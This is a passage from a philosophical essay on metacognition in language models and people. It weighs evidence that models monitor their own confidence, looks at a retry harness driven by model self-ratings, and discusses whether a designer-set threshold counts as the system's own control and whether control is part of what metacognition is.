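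Models' confidence also goes down as their traces get longer. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found this in the confidence that models, especially DeepSeek-R1, stated on difficult science questions. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found it in models that answer questions about images, measuring confidence by the probabilities the models gave to the words of their answers. Even so, the paper reports that reasoning raised these models' confidence on average, and suggests that a model commits itself to what it has already written.

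*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) tested whether the judgment could come from the trace. Another model read DeepSeek's reasoning and predicted its answer and confidence. Given about 3,400 tokens, this reader scored an AUROC of 0.841 at telling right answers from wrong ones, against 0.851 for DeepSeek's own confidence. The researchers conclude that DeepSeek has no separate, directly accessible sense of its uncertainty and has to reason to bring it out. The result doesn't fully support this, because the two sets of confidence scores correlated at only 0.57. The reader was about as accurate as DeepSeek but often disagreed about which answers to trust. DeepSeek may have used some information that the reader didn't have, and ignored some that the reader used.

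Even a judgment that a model bases on its own effort could affect what it does next, such as whether it checks its answer or starts again.

### Retrying when the model has doubts

Cao and colleagues tested this by asking nine models for two ratings between 0 and 1. Before solving a problem, a model rated whether it felt it knew the answer, without working anything out. After solving it, the model rated how likely its answer was to be correct. Cao and colleagues call these ratings a feeling of knowing and a judgment of learning, though in Nelson and Narens's terms the second is a confidence judgment. For most models, both ratings were higher on questions the model got right. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating after solving had an AUROC of 0.745.

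The length of the models' reasoning did not follow these ratings consistently. Anthropic's models often wrote shorter traces when they were confident, while several open-weight models wrote longer ones. Cao and colleagues conclude that models know when they know but don't act on it. That is too strong for Anthropic's models, whose shorter traces are what one would expect if they were saving effort on easy questions. The claim should also be tested with the ratings given before solving, because ratings given afterwards could not have influenced the length of the reasoning.

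They then built a harness that acts on the ratings:

1. The model gives its rating before solving.
2. It solves the problem and rates its answer.
3. A small classifier, fitted to the model's ratings and results on 100 other questions, decides from the two ratings whether to stop or try again.
4. On a new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons for doubt, but not its earlier reasoning. It can make up to four attempts.
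5. If there are several attempts, a fresh copy of the model reads them, without the ratings, and picks one.

They compared the harness with other ways of using more computation on 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last column shows each method's extra cost per extra right answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Attempts | Cost per question | Cost per extra right answer |
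|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 | – |
| Criticise the answer and revise it | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 | about $4 |
| Add "Wait" to prolong the reasoning | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 | about $12 |
| Four attempts, chosen by a scoring model | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 | about $69 |
| Four attempts, combined by a language model | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 | about $21 |
| Harness using the ratings | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 | about $6 |

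The harness was the most accurate method, and it cost just over half as much as making four attempts at every question. Revision cost less per extra correct answer but added less than half as many as the harness. These costs are rough. On the science questions, revising took 1.7 attempts on average but cost less than a single attempt ($0.41 against $0.50), which suggests that the prices reflect more than the number of attempts.

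The full harness needs to be compared with one that retries at random, because a model may gain from extra attempts even if its doubts don't match its errors. Cao and colleagues made this comparison on 100 questions. The full harness got 47.0% right, and random retries with the same average number of attempts got 45.7%. This difference of about one question is far too small to show that the ratings raised accuracy. There is better evidence that the ratings helped decide when to stop. When the full harness stopped after one attempt, its answer was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% for random stopping.

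Hiding the earlier reasoning may matter as much as the ratings. When the model was given its previous traces in full, accuracy was 40.0%, though with 100 questions this difference is uncertain too. Oh and Gobet cite Luo and colleagues' finding that models seldom recover from a poor start and lose almost 20% of their accuracy as a result. If so, a model with low confidence in its reasoning would do better to start afresh than to continue the same trace, much as a student stuck on a word might come back to it later.

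Cao and colleagues also tested the harness on only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. This model was unusually suitable, because it was the only one of the nine whose ratings passed all their checks on resolution and calibration.

### Two reasons to think for longer

Multiplying two six-digit numbers by hand takes more steps than multiplying two two-digit numbers, so a person who follows the procedure will write more without having to judge how well she is doing. She will also write more if she suspects a mistake in her result and repeats the calculation, this time because she has assessed her own work. Both processes produce a correlation between difficulty and length, as does a router, which assesses only the question.

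To separate them, an experimenter has to hold constant both the question and the reasoning so far, and change only the assessment. Let *x* be the question, *w* the trace up to some point, and *M* the model's internal signal of how well it is doing. The model's own assessment affects how long it reasons if

P(stops | do(*M* = *m*), *x*, *w*) ≠ P(stops | do(*M* = *m*′), *x*, *w*)

for some two levels of the signal. Holding *w* constant is essential, because a trace that already contains a finished proof will usually end soon, however the model assesses it.

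Researchers could test whether confidence affects reasoning length by interrupting an open-weight model partway through several hundred problems, making it answer immediately, and finding a direction in its activations that predicts whether the answer is right. Because the model doesn't choose when to stop, this direction is less likely to include a tendency to stop, which was the weakness of Kumaran and colleagues' steering vector. They would then continue from the same interrupted traces, steer the model towards doubt or confidence, and count how many more tokens it writes. Steering by the same amount in random directions would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model. If length depends only on the problem, steering towards doubt or confidence should change it no more than steering in random directions.

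The reverse experiment lengthens the reasoning trace and measures the model's judgment. *U-Space* does something close to this by keeping the question and answer fixed and adding reasoning that should not change how certain the model is. As the trace grew, some measures of uncertainty rose and others fell, which the paper attributes to how each measure combines information across the trace. A measure that changes when nothing relevant has been added is partly measuring length. If a model's stated confidence fell in the same experiment, that would be good evidence that the model judges difficulty by its own effort, as Koriat and colleagues think people do.

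The four tests give different results for the four ways of varying computation.

| | Informative signal | Causal use | Effect on processing | Responsiveness to stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graves's halting unit | Uncertain, since the halting value need not track progress | Passes by construction | Passes | Fails after training, when τ is fixed |
| Router | Fails if it reads only the question | Passes by construction | Passes | Passes only if someone resets it |
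| Reasoning model deciding when to stop | Passes in part, since length and stated confidence predict errors | Not shown | Passes if the signal is causal | Length follows an effort setting, but its response to the cost of errors is untested here |
| Cao and colleagues' harness | Passes for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Passes by construction | Passes: doubt leads to another attempt | Fails unless someone changes the stopping rule |

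The harness comes closest to the person with the puzzles, because it uses an assessment of the model's own answer to decide whether to continue. But its stopping rule is the same after the third attempt as after the first, whereas Ackerman's students would have lowered their standards by then. If no answer meets the rule, the harness continues until it runs out of attempts. Whether the control belongs to the model is a separate question, since engineers fitted the rule and the model only supplied the ratings.

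## Whose control is it when a designer sets the threshold?

In Cao and colleagues' harness, a low rating from the model leads to another attempt, but engineers wrote the rule that connects the two. The company's email classifier is a simpler case, because an engineer just typed in the threshold of 0.8 below which emails go to a clerk. Confidence affects what happens next in both, but a critic can object that the engineers are doing the controlling and only use the confidence to do it:

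1. A system controls itself only if the system itself settles what its self-evaluation leads to.
2. In many AI systems, a designer settles this.
3. So those systems don't control themselves, however well their confidence tracks their errors.

"Settles" can mean two things here. The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished the *triggering cause* of a process, which sets it off, from its *structuring cause*, which arranged things so that the trigger would have that effect. In his example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Similarly, if the classifier gives an email a confidence of 0.72, that number triggers the transfer to the clerk, and the engineer's line of code is a structuring cause.

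If "settling" means triggering, premise 2 is false even for the fixed cutoff, because the engineer has never seen the email. If it means structuring, premise 2 is true for many systems, but premise 1 then requires that a system wired itself, which nobody has done completely. The objection therefore depends on how much a system must contribute to its own wiring.

Designers also differ in how much they decide. The engineer who types 0.8 chooses the signal, the threshold and the action. A developer who trains a model by penalising wrong answers chooses the size of the penalty, and the model learns through training which internal states accompany errors. Writers on agency suggest four features that might distinguish such cases, though they mostly discuss action in general rather than thresholds.

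### Inside the system

Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, describe a common view that living things are agents because their parts work together, which gives them a special causal power over themselves. Their own account also centres on control within hierarchical structures. If control has to be internal, the control exerted by a cutoff is the classifier's own only if the cutoff is part of the classifier.

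An engineer can move the threshold into the network in a few minutes by adding a unit that subtracts 0.8 from the confidence and outputs "send to clerk" whenever the result is negative. Every email still goes to the same place, so if the classifier didn't control itself before, this change can hardly have made it do so.

Judging whose rule it is by where it is stored also excludes too much. If a student writes "two right answers before I put a card aside" on a sticky note, the rule is still hers.

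A better version of this mark would be how much else in the system depends on the rule. An engineer can delete the extra unit and leave the classifier otherwise unchanged, whereas a student who lost all sense of when to stop would also have trouble dividing her time in an exam and knowing when to ask for help. But this dependence is a matter of degree, and it no longer has much to do with where the rule is.

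### Learned or written in

Dretske held that behaviour is action only if thought governs it, and that this requires learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's three conditions. An internal state must correlate with some feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce a behaviour when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three. It learns to peck when its visual system is in a certain state, partly because that state occurs when red pellets are present.

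We can apply these conditions to self-evaluation by replacing the feature of the environment with the system's own errors. A tendency to decline would then be the model's own if the model had learned to decline in a low-confidence state because that state had accompanied errors. The fixed cutoff nearly meets the conditions, because low confidence does accompany errors and the cutoff exists for that reason, but the engineer learned this, not the model.

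Daniel Dennett objected in 1991 that it is unclear why learning has to make this connection, since evolution or design could also make it. Butlin replies that without the learning requirement, a thermostat would count as an agent, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He adds that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew, but accepts that the requirement needs more defence. The learning requirement is especially doubtful for metacognition. If toddlers were born with a tendency to look to a parent when they forget where a toy is, the tendency would still seem to be theirs.

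Butlin's own complaint is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. The image classifier AlexNet learned from labelled pictures and meets them all, but it pursues no goal. Butlin therefore requires the learning to be sensitive to *instrumental value*, meaning that it takes account of how outputs affect later inputs and promotes success over a whole episode. Many reinforcement learners do this by updating the value *Q* of taking action *a* in state *s* in proportion to

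R + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the value of the best action in the next state, and γ discounts later rewards.

Suppose an AI assistant loses 0.05 points for interrupting the user with a question, but the user's reply lets it give an answer worth 0.75 points. If the assistant initially values the question at 0 and doesn't discount later rewards, the formula gives −0.05 + 0.75 − 0 = 0.70. This raises the value of asking, so the assistant comes to ask because the reply makes that answer possible.

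A classifier that learns a rejection output from labelled examples passes Dretske's test but fails Butlin's, because sending one email to the clerk has no effect on which email comes next. Butlin also says programs that learn which slot machine pays best are not generally agents, since their choices don't change the state they face. By the same reasoning, learning to choose between answering and declining would fail if either choice ended the exchange, while learning to search or ask questions could pass. This difference is close to the distinction between output filtering and process regulation. But Butlin's account is about what makes something an agent, and an agent can follow a threshold that somebody else set.

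Butlin's account also makes agency depend on history. If engineers trained a second assistant to copy the first one's choices from labelled examples, the two could behave identically, but only the first would be an agent. Butlin thinks that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance, would not immediately be an agent either. This is hard to accept for self-regulation, because if the replica noticed that she kept forgetting *écureuil* and went back to the card, she would be doing exactly what the student does.

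Learning does not remove the designer's influence either. Suppose a developer trains a model on the scoring that made 0.8 the best threshold, which deducts 4 points for each error. If training works perfectly, the model will end up with the same threshold that the engineer typed. The developer has set the threshold by setting the penalty, and the model has learned only how to recognise a doubtful answer.

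### Moving with the costs

When the penalty for errors rose, the Haifa students became more cautious without anyone adjusting their threshold for them. So a threshold might belong to a system if the system adjusts it as penalties change.

But a designer can program the adjustment too. An engineer could replace 0.8 with the formula *L*/(1 + *L*) and have the program read the penalty *L* from a form that the complaints department fills in. The cutoff would then follow the costs more exactly than the students did, but the engineer would still have chosen the formula.

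A threshold can also be someone's own even if it never changes. A scientist who refuses to publish any result she is less than 95% sure of, whatever anyone offers her, has a rigid threshold, and it is hers partly because other people's incentives don't change it.

A system's ability to adjust its own threshold is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the control to belong to the system. It does show what the system can do unaided, and an experimenter can test for it without knowing how the system was built.

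### Correcting for interference

In 1978, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action because the agent guides it while it happens, not because of the events that caused it. The agent need not intervene. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but she is guiding the car as long as she would correct it if it drifted.

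The philosopher Joëlle Proust has applied this account to mental actions, such as trying to remember a word. Suppose the student is trying to recall the French for "squirrel" and keeps thinking of *écurie*, which means "stable". She senses that it is wrong, sets it aside and tries another cue. On Proust's view, she makes this correction through metacognition, which is therefore part of what makes remembering something she does rather than something that happens to her.

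A fixed cutoff does not adjust when the confidence scores become unreliable. If a fault raised every score by 0.1, emails that should score only 0.7 would reach the cutoff of 0.8, and the program would file them. An engineer could instead build a program that checks a sample of filed emails against the clerk's judgment each week and raises the cutoff whenever more than 2% were misfiled. After the fault, the cutoff would climb towards 0.9 without anyone resetting it.

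But many mechanisms compensate for interference without being agents. A thermostat does so when someone opens a window. Frankfurt recognised a similar problem in people: a person's pupils widen when the light fades, but the person doesn't widen them. He therefore required the guidance to come from a mechanism with which the agent can be identified. That gives the right answer about pupils, but it assumes we already know which mechanisms belong to the agent, which is what we need to determine for the threshold.

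Proust's account of learning offers a way to identify those mechanisms. Proust describes a model in which people compare their present confidence with a running average of how earlier confidence turned out, and learn from the mismatch which cues to trust. The correcting mechanism would then be the student's own because her successes and failures calibrated it. This proposal combines guidance with origin and works better than either alone. But the self-correcting email program also adjusts to its own record of errors, so anyone who accepts the proposal has to grant that program some ownership of its cutoff.

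### People's thresholds have designers too

A strict version of premise 1 rules out people, so the critic of AI systems needs a version that people can satisfy. Evolution gave the student a brain that can feel doubt. Her teacher told her to put a card aside after two right answers, and the exam board decided how many marks she would lose for a mistake. If a designer's influence means that a classifier doesn't control itself, the student shouldn't count as controlling herself either.

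Dennett made a similar argument about meaning. He imagined someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect her body. She will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. Dennett argued that if the robot's purposes are merely borrowed from her, then ours are borrowed too, since natural selection shaped us to preserve our genes.

This parity argument shows that a system can control itself even if someone else shaped its policy. The student and the classifier still differ in at least three ways.

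An instruction works through the student's own thinking. She has to read that errors lose four marks, work out what that implies for a doubtful answer and decide whether to act on it. An engineer's edit to a threshold takes effect whatever the classifier computes. A threshold in a prompt is in this respect more like the instruction, because the model has to process it, and models follow stated thresholds inexactly and in different ways. But evolution did not work through anyone's understanding, so this difference applies only to influences that came after it.

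The student can also change the rule if it works badly. If she puts cards aside after two right answers and still fails a practice test, she may decide to wait for three. People often fail to make such changes, like the students who dropped flashcards too early, but the classifier can't change its rule at all. The self-correcting program can change its cutoff but not its 2% target.

The marks matter to the student, whereas a misfiled complaint harms the company and not the classifier. This difference may be important for deciding whom to blame or whose interests count, but it seems less important for metacognition, because an accountant can check her own work carefully even when all the money belongs to a client.

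Asking which parts of a policy a system sets is therefore more useful than asking whether the whole policy is its own. The exam board sets the penalty, but the student chooses her threshold and can decide that she only needs a pass. The self-correcting program sets its cutoff, but not the penalty or the goal. The classifier with a fixed cutoff sets none of the three.

### From a fixed cutoff to a student

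The table applies the four marks to six kinds of AI system and, for comparison, to the student. Each judgment is about the classifier or model alone, not any separate program that acts on its signal.

| System | Inside the system | Learned | Moves with costs | Corrects for interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff on a classifier | No | No | No | No |
| Cutoff that an engineer retunes | No | No, the engineer finds it from data | Only through the engineer | Only through the engineer |
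| Trained rejection output | Yes | Yes for Dretske, no for Butlin | No | Not after training |
| Threshold in a prompt | In part, since the number comes from the user | In part, since the model learned to follow instructions | Only if the user works out a new number | Not tested |
| Harness that reads the model's ratings | No | No, engineers fitted the rule | No | No, the harness makes the correction |
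| Trained abstention that moves with the stakes | Yes | Yes for Dretske, and for Butlin if training covered several steps | Yes | Not tested |
| Student in an exam that penalises errors | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, within limits |

The marks don't rank the systems in a single order. A trained rejection output is learned and sits inside the network, but after training it doesn't adjust when the stakes change. A threshold in a prompt comes from outside, but the user can change it at any time. Which system has more control of its own depends on whether the question is how the rule arose or what the system can do with it now. The second question seems more relevant to a definition of metacognition as regulation.

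A critic might deny that the control belongs to the classifier, and the case for this is clearest when an engineer retunes the cutoff. The engineer notices that errors have risen, finds the cause and chooses a new number. The classifier and the engineer together correct for interference, but the correction stops when the engineer is away.

A model that abstained more when mistakes were more serious would answer most of the objection, but this case has the least evidence. The models in RiskEval hardly responded to penalties, and a model trained to respond might do so only for the point schemes used in its training. A fair test would describe the stakes in an unfamiliar way, for example by saying that a wrong dose would harm a patient, without mentioning points.

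Researchers could test guidance by steering an open-weight model towards overconfidence, asking it a series of questions and telling it after each one whether it was right. If the model began to decline to answer more often as its mistakes accumulated, it would be correcting for the interference. A second run without feedback would show whether it was just becoming more cautious as the conversation went on.

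The student's control also has limits. The Haifa students kept giving wrong answers to deceptive questions even though wrong answers were penalised, but nobody had told them which answers were wrong. People also need feedback to correct their errors, so the comparison with models is fair only if both receive it.

### Counting the harness as part of the system

A defender of Cao and colleagues' harness can reply that the model and the harness form one system. The model rates its answers and the harness decides whether to try again, so together they monitor and control. Similarly, deactivating part of a monkey's frontal cortex can impair its judgments about its memory without impairing the memory itself, but we still attribute metacognition to the whole monkey.

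This reply is reasonable, but one consequence is that the credit for the control belongs to the model and harness together. These results don't show that Claude Sonnet 4.6 regulates its own effort, because the same model with no harness, or with one that ignored the ratings, would not retry when it was unsure.

The reply also needs a limit on what counts as part of the system. If the harness is part of it, the engineers who fitted the stopping rule may be too, and then a company that retunes its classifier every month would be a single metacognitive system. Dretske's distinction would include the harness, which takes part in each decision to stop or retry, but exclude the engineers, who only arranged for it to do so. It would also include an engineer who reviews individual answers while the system is running.

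That boundary makes some unexpected pairs count as self-regulating. Nelson and Narens's "spylike" student knew which words she hadn't learned but couldn't turn the cards. Suppose her tutor starts watching her face and returns to any word that makes her frown. Together they now regulate her study, though she still can't do so alone. Anyone who credits the model and harness with self-regulation should credit this pair too, and should be equally willing to say that the student alone lacks it.

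Even if the model and harness count as one system, that only places the rule inside the system. Engineers still set the rule, and it doesn't change with the stakes. The harness can recover from a bad first attempt by starting again, which is a real form of guidance, but it would not detect a fault that raised all the model's ratings. By the same reasoning, an email classifier and its fixed cutoff also form a system with an internal rule, so combining the parts makes that requirement easier to meet without adding any other kind of control.

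The model and the harness are also unusually easy to separate. An engineer can connect the harness to another model in an afternoon, but the new model's ratings may mean something different. A stopping rule that worked for the old model might then stop the new one too early or never. The engineer has to test the new pair, and may find that it does not retry the right questions.

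## Is control part of what metacognition is, or evidence for it?

Whether control belongs to a model, its harness or an engineer matters only if metacognition requires control. The student whose tutor turns the cards knows which words she hasn't learned but can't act on that knowledge. If control is part of what metacognition is, she lacks metacognition, at least while the tutor has the cards. If control is only a sign of monitoring, as a fever is a sign of infection, she may have metacognition that we can't see in her behaviour. Some philosophers think metacognition consists of thoughts about one's own mind, which can occur with or without control. A middle position is that an animal can register something about its own knowledge without having such thoughts.

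### Who holds which position

Proust gives the clearest basis for the view that control is part of what metacognition is. She defines metacognition by its function, as a set of abilities that let an individual control and monitor its own cognitive activity. In an interview with 3:16 AM, she counts deciding how to act as part of metacognition, along with predicting one's ability and evaluating the outcome.

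Not all of Proust's texts require control, though. An earlier definition of hers, quoted in Nagel's *The Meanings of Metacognition* (2014), requires only that one part of the mind be "evaluated or represented by another subsystem". She also counts the three-year-olds who looked longer at the confident smileys as showing metacognition, although their looking regulated nothing. She may mean only that monitoring exists for the sake of control, even if some instances don't lead to it.

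Hampton's requirements for animal experiments fit the evidential view better. He asks for a second behaviour from which researchers can "infer monitoring or regulation". Proust restates this as a behaviour "whose goal is to regulate the primary behavior". The children with the smileys meet Hampton's version, because their looking tracked their accuracy, but they don't meet Proust's.

Hampton needs behaviour as evidence because animals can't report what they know. He also warns that control can't show what a judgment is based on, since judgments with different bases can guide behaviour. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your own memory, which nobody else can do. If a friend asks whether you could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology, you judge from your general expertise, and your friend could do that as well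 as you can.

If control is only evidence, other evidence could replace it. Proust describes an experiment by Kepecs and Mainen in which rats sorted mixtures of smells by the stronger component and then waited several seconds for a reward. They could give up and start again, so how long they waited indicated how confident they were. About 20% of the neurons in a region at the front of the brain predicted whether the rat had chosen correctly, and their activity followed accuracy rather than expected reward. In principle, a researcher could read confidence from these neurons in a rat that had no way to restart. But researchers interpret the activity as confidence partly because it matched the rats' behaviour, so the neural evidence isn't wholly independent of control.

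In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers separates two senses of the word. A process can be "meta" because it is above other processes, monitoring and controlling them, or because it represents them. Directing attention and resolving conflicts between plans are metacognitive in the first sense, and control is part of what metacognition is in that sense. A thought such as "I have forgotten that word" is metacognitive in the second sense. Carruthers calls such thoughts *metarepresentational*, and they need not control anything. He suggests dropping the word "metacognition" altogether to avoid confusion.

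On his account, Hampton's monkeys show executive control but not thoughts about their minds. A monkey could follow the rule "take the test only if this picture was on the screen" by consulting a memory image of the picture. A person might describe the same strategy as "I took the test if I could remember", but the strategy refers only to the screen. Hampton also considers a different mechanism, a kind of flag indicating that a memory is present without revealing its content. A monkey with such a flag would have information about its own memory. Declining the test doesn't show which mechanism a monkey uses, because with either one it would decline when it had forgotten the picture.

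Carruthers proposes a way to separate the two senses. He predicts that people who have difficulty representing mental states, as many people with autism or schizophrenia do, will still opt out of hard questions sensibly but will judge their own uncertainty less accurately. Danion found that patients' decisions followed their confidence ratings less closely, which fits this prediction. A proper test would also have to show that the patients were as good as healthy people at choosing which answers to withhold.

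### Monitoring or estimating risk?

Carruthers has argued since 2008 that simpler states can explain the animal results. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, explain animals' behaviour under uncertainty as a response to estimated risk, and their search for information as curiosity. According to Proust, Carruthers thinks that a feeling such as curiosity can direct an animal's attention without telling it anything about its own mind. So he accepts that these feelings control mental activity but denies that they monitor it.

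Proust replies that animals respond to how well they are doing, not just to the reward they expect. In one experiment she cites, by Zakrzewski and colleagues, monkeys earned tokens for sorting displays of dots and lost all of them if they made a mistake. They could cash in their tokens before answering, but then had to sit through a time-out. They cashed in mostly when they were uncertain. A dislike of difficult displays can't explain this, because cashing in didn't remove the display. But a monkey that estimated its risk would do the same, since the risk depends on how likely a mistake is and how many tokens it would lose.

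The infant evidence has a similar weakness. Goupil and Kouider hid a toy in one of two boxes, waited, and let infants of 12 and 18 months point to a box and search it. The toy was out of reach, so the length of the search showed how confident the infants were. Proust argues that if the infants were relying only on the strength of their memory, their persistence should have depended only on the delay, but it also depended on whether they were right. However, memories can differ in strength after the same delay, and an infant with a stronger memory would choose correctly more often and search for longer.

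In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, Langland-Hassan discusses an objection by the psychologist Josef Perner, who suggests a third explanation for an animal's choices, that it may decline a trial because it finds the trial difficult. That judgment depends on the animal's abilities, but so does a person's judgment that a room is hot, and nobody calls that metacognition. Langland-Hassan answers that difficulty matters more than heat because people can use it to learn about themselves, by following the rule "if the question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer". A monkey without the concept of knowledge can't apply the rule, but it can judge difficulty, which is the rule's starting point.

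Carruthers and Williams have since moved towards the middle position. They now think that curiosity and failed memory searches involve signals that mean *unknown*, and that many animals use a signal of how busy their attention and working memory are to decide whether to make a mental effort. These signals represent something about the animal's own processing, but the animal doesn't need a concept of mind to have them. This partly answers Proust, who had asked whether a curious animal only detects that it doesn't know or also monitors how uncertain it is. The effort signal comes in degrees, though a signal that means *unknown* could be all or nothing.

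### Does an evaluation have to guide anything?

Proust doesn't set out the argument for the constitutive view in steps, but her account of metacognitive feelings suggests this one:

1. A state evaluates a system's processing only if it has the function of guiding that processing.
2. A state that guides nothing has no such function.
3. So a state that guides nothing does not evaluate the system's processing.
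4. Metacognition requires such an evaluation, so a system whose states guide nothing does not have metacognition.

The idea of a function helps to explain how an evaluation can be wrong. Suppose the student yawns more over words that she will later forget. Her yawns predict her results, but they can't be mistaken, unlike her confidence that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Confidence can be mistaken because it has a function, which it performs badly on this question. The same reasoning explains why the flashcard app's unopened file of study times doesn't assess anything.

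Premise 2 is false if it means that the state guides nothing at the moment. A smoke alarm with a broken siren still has the function of warning people. The premise is more plausible for a kind of state that has never guided anything.

Premise 1 is the weaker one, because an evaluation could have a different function. If the student tells her quiz team that she is only 40% sure, her evaluation of her own memory guides what her teammates do. Some researchers think people became able to state their confidence because it helps groups coordinate. A defender could count guiding other people as well, but then the standard error that a statistics program prints for its reader would also qualify. The argument therefore gives good reason to think an evaluation needs some function, but much less reason to think the function has to be regulating the system that makes it.

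### Knowing without being able to act

A paralysed woman tries to recall a neighbour's name, fails, and knows that she has forgotten it. She can't ask anyone or look it up, but she can run through the alphabet to find the first letter, or give up and think about something else. Both are control in Nelson and Narens's sense, so her case shows only that control doesn't require movement.

In 1994, the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground that have sensations, thoughts, desires and a deep interest in the weather, but no disposition to behave in any way. Suppose one of them wonders whether it rained yesterday and realises that it has forgotten. Like the paralysed woman, it might still be able to direct its thoughts. To rule out all control, we have to suppose that its thoughts, including "I have forgotten whether it rained yesterday", simply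 come and go. If that is possible, the creature monitors its memory without controlling anything or even being disposed to.

Some philosophers deny that such a case is possible, because they think that having a belief partly consists in being disposed to act and reason in certain ways. But on their view the creature doesn't believe that it is raining either. Anyone who grants the creature beliefs about the weather has little reason to deny it beliefs about its own memory. So for explicit thoughts like this one, the control requirement has to rest on a general theory of belief rather than on anything specific to metacognition.

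The control requirement is more convincing for feelings. A toddler who has forgotten where a toy is may feel uneasy without having any concept of forgetting. The natural explanation for why her unease is about her memory, rather than about the room, is that it sends her to a parent when her memory fails her. Being caused by a failed memory search doesn't seem enough to make the unease about her memory, because a failed search may also make her blink, and a blink isn't about anything. Proust distinguishes *procedural* metacognition, which works through such feelings, from *conceptual* metacognition, which works through beliefs about oneself. Control is plausibly part of what procedural metacognition is, but it is more likely to be a normal effect of conceptual metacognition.

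### Is a disposition enough?

A defender of the constitutive view can answer these cases by requiring only a disposition to regulate behaviour. If the tutor gave the cards back, the student would study the words she hadn't learned, so she has metacognition even while he holds them. Only a creature like the modified Weather Watcher would still count against the view, and the defender may be willing to say that it lacks metacognition.

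Like the causal test, the disposition needs a limit, or the flashcard app's unopened file would pass. A reasonable limit is to allow changes in the system's circumstances but not in the system itself. Giving the student her cards changes her circumstances, while connecting the file to the cards would change the app.

This limit works badly for language models, because a prompt is part of a model's circumstances and a model can follow many instructions. A user could ask the model to rate its answer and start again if the rating is below 70%. If the model complies, it has the disposition, even though the user supplied the entire link between signal and action. A defender could keep the requirement from becoming trivial by asking for a link that the system makes without being told how. The Haifa students made such a link when they raised their thresholds, while the models in RiskEval did not.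 But people learn some of these links from teachers, so the distinction is a matter of degree.

### Sight, touch and balance

The example in Nagel's paper is how the brain combines information from different senses, though writers on metacognition credit her with the objection that keeping one's balance would count as metacognition if control were enough.

Suppose a person looks at a box and holds it. Sight suggests that it is 50 millimetres wide and touch suggests 56. Let σ be the typical error of each sense. The most accurate combination weights each estimate by 1/σ²:

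width = (50/σ²ₛ + 56/σ²ₜ) / (1/σ²ₛ + 1/σ²ₜ),

where *s* stands for sight and *t* for touch. In daylight, with errors of 1 and 2 millimetres, sight gets 80% of the weight and the result is 51.2. At dusk, if the error of sight rises to 4, it gets only 20% and the result is 54.8.

Nagel reports that people's brains come very close to the best weighting of the senses. She says that nobody considers this metacognitive, although it looks like regulation by self-evaluation, since information about how reliable a sense is changes how much the brain relies on it. When sight is poor, a wider spread of neurons responds to what the person sees, which automatically reduces the influence of sight. No separate process reads an estimate of error, so by Proust's earlier definition no subsystem evaluates another.

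Langland-Hassan raises a related problem with counting every process that monitors and controls another as metacognitive. The brain guides movement by comparing predicted with actual results, so "fly-swatting and jump-roping" would qualify too. Carruthers, whom Proust quotes, complains that including such processes "completely trivializes the notion".

Proust develops the opening section's reply about balance, arguing that metacognition regulates activities aimed at information and works through conscious feelings. Someone about to leap over a stream usually wonders whether she can jump it, not whether she knows enough to jump. Proust adds that metacognition belongs to the whole person or animal, who can use these feelings or decide to ignore them.

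Requiring an informational aim rules out balance and fly-swatting, but not sight and touch, because estimating the width of a box is a way of getting information. Proust has to exclude that case by saying it happens below the level of the person and without conscious feelings.

Requiring consciousness would exclude the people in Reder's experiments who switched strategies without noticing, and would mean that nobody could decide whether an AI system has metacognition before deciding whether it is conscious. Combining the informational aim with Nagel's point that a separate process has to read the signal avoids these problems. This excludes balance, fly-swatting and the combination of sight and touch, and leaves the question of consciousness open. It also counts Graves's network as metacognitive, because its halting unit reads the network's state and determines whether to continue. Anyone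 who finds that result absurd will need to add a further condition.

Nagel argues that a feeling guides a person's thinking only when the person takes it to be about one of her own mental states. In the study of assertiveness that Koriat and colleagues describe, people who struggled to recall twelve examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive. The effect disappeared in a further experiment, in which the researchers told people that the music they were hearing made such memories harder to recall. The difficulty apparently influenced people only when they took it as information about themselves.

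Another of Nagel's examples supports her less well. People normally judge statements that are easy to read as more likely to be true. After feedback that the easy ones were false, they reversed this tendency, and the reversal carried over to statements that felt easy only because they had seen them flashed on the screen earlier. But they reported no awareness that ease of reading affected them. Nagel compares what they learned to a cat learning that the sound of a can opener means food. A cat can learn that by association, without concepts, so people may be able to learn what ease means without thinking about their own minds.

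### What depends on the choice

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. It is more than 50% confident in 550 of the right answers and in only 50 of the wrong ones. But it declines only questions about medicine, regardless of how confident it is or how serious an error would be. The table shows how each position applies to this model and three other cases.

| Case | Control is constitutive (strict) | Control is evidence | Thoughts about one's own mind | Middle position |
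|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student whose tutor holds the cards | No metacognition for now | Monitoring, which she can report | Metacognition | Metacognition |
| Monkey that declines when it has forgotten | Metacognition | Probably monitoring, if other explanations fail | Not shown | Metacognition if its signal means *unknown* |
| Combining sight and touch | Metacognition, unless a further condition excludes it | Control without separate monitoring | No metacognition | No metacognition |
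| Model with good confidence and a fixed refusal rule | No metacognition | Monitoring with poor control | Depends on whether it has such thoughts | Depends on what its signal represents |

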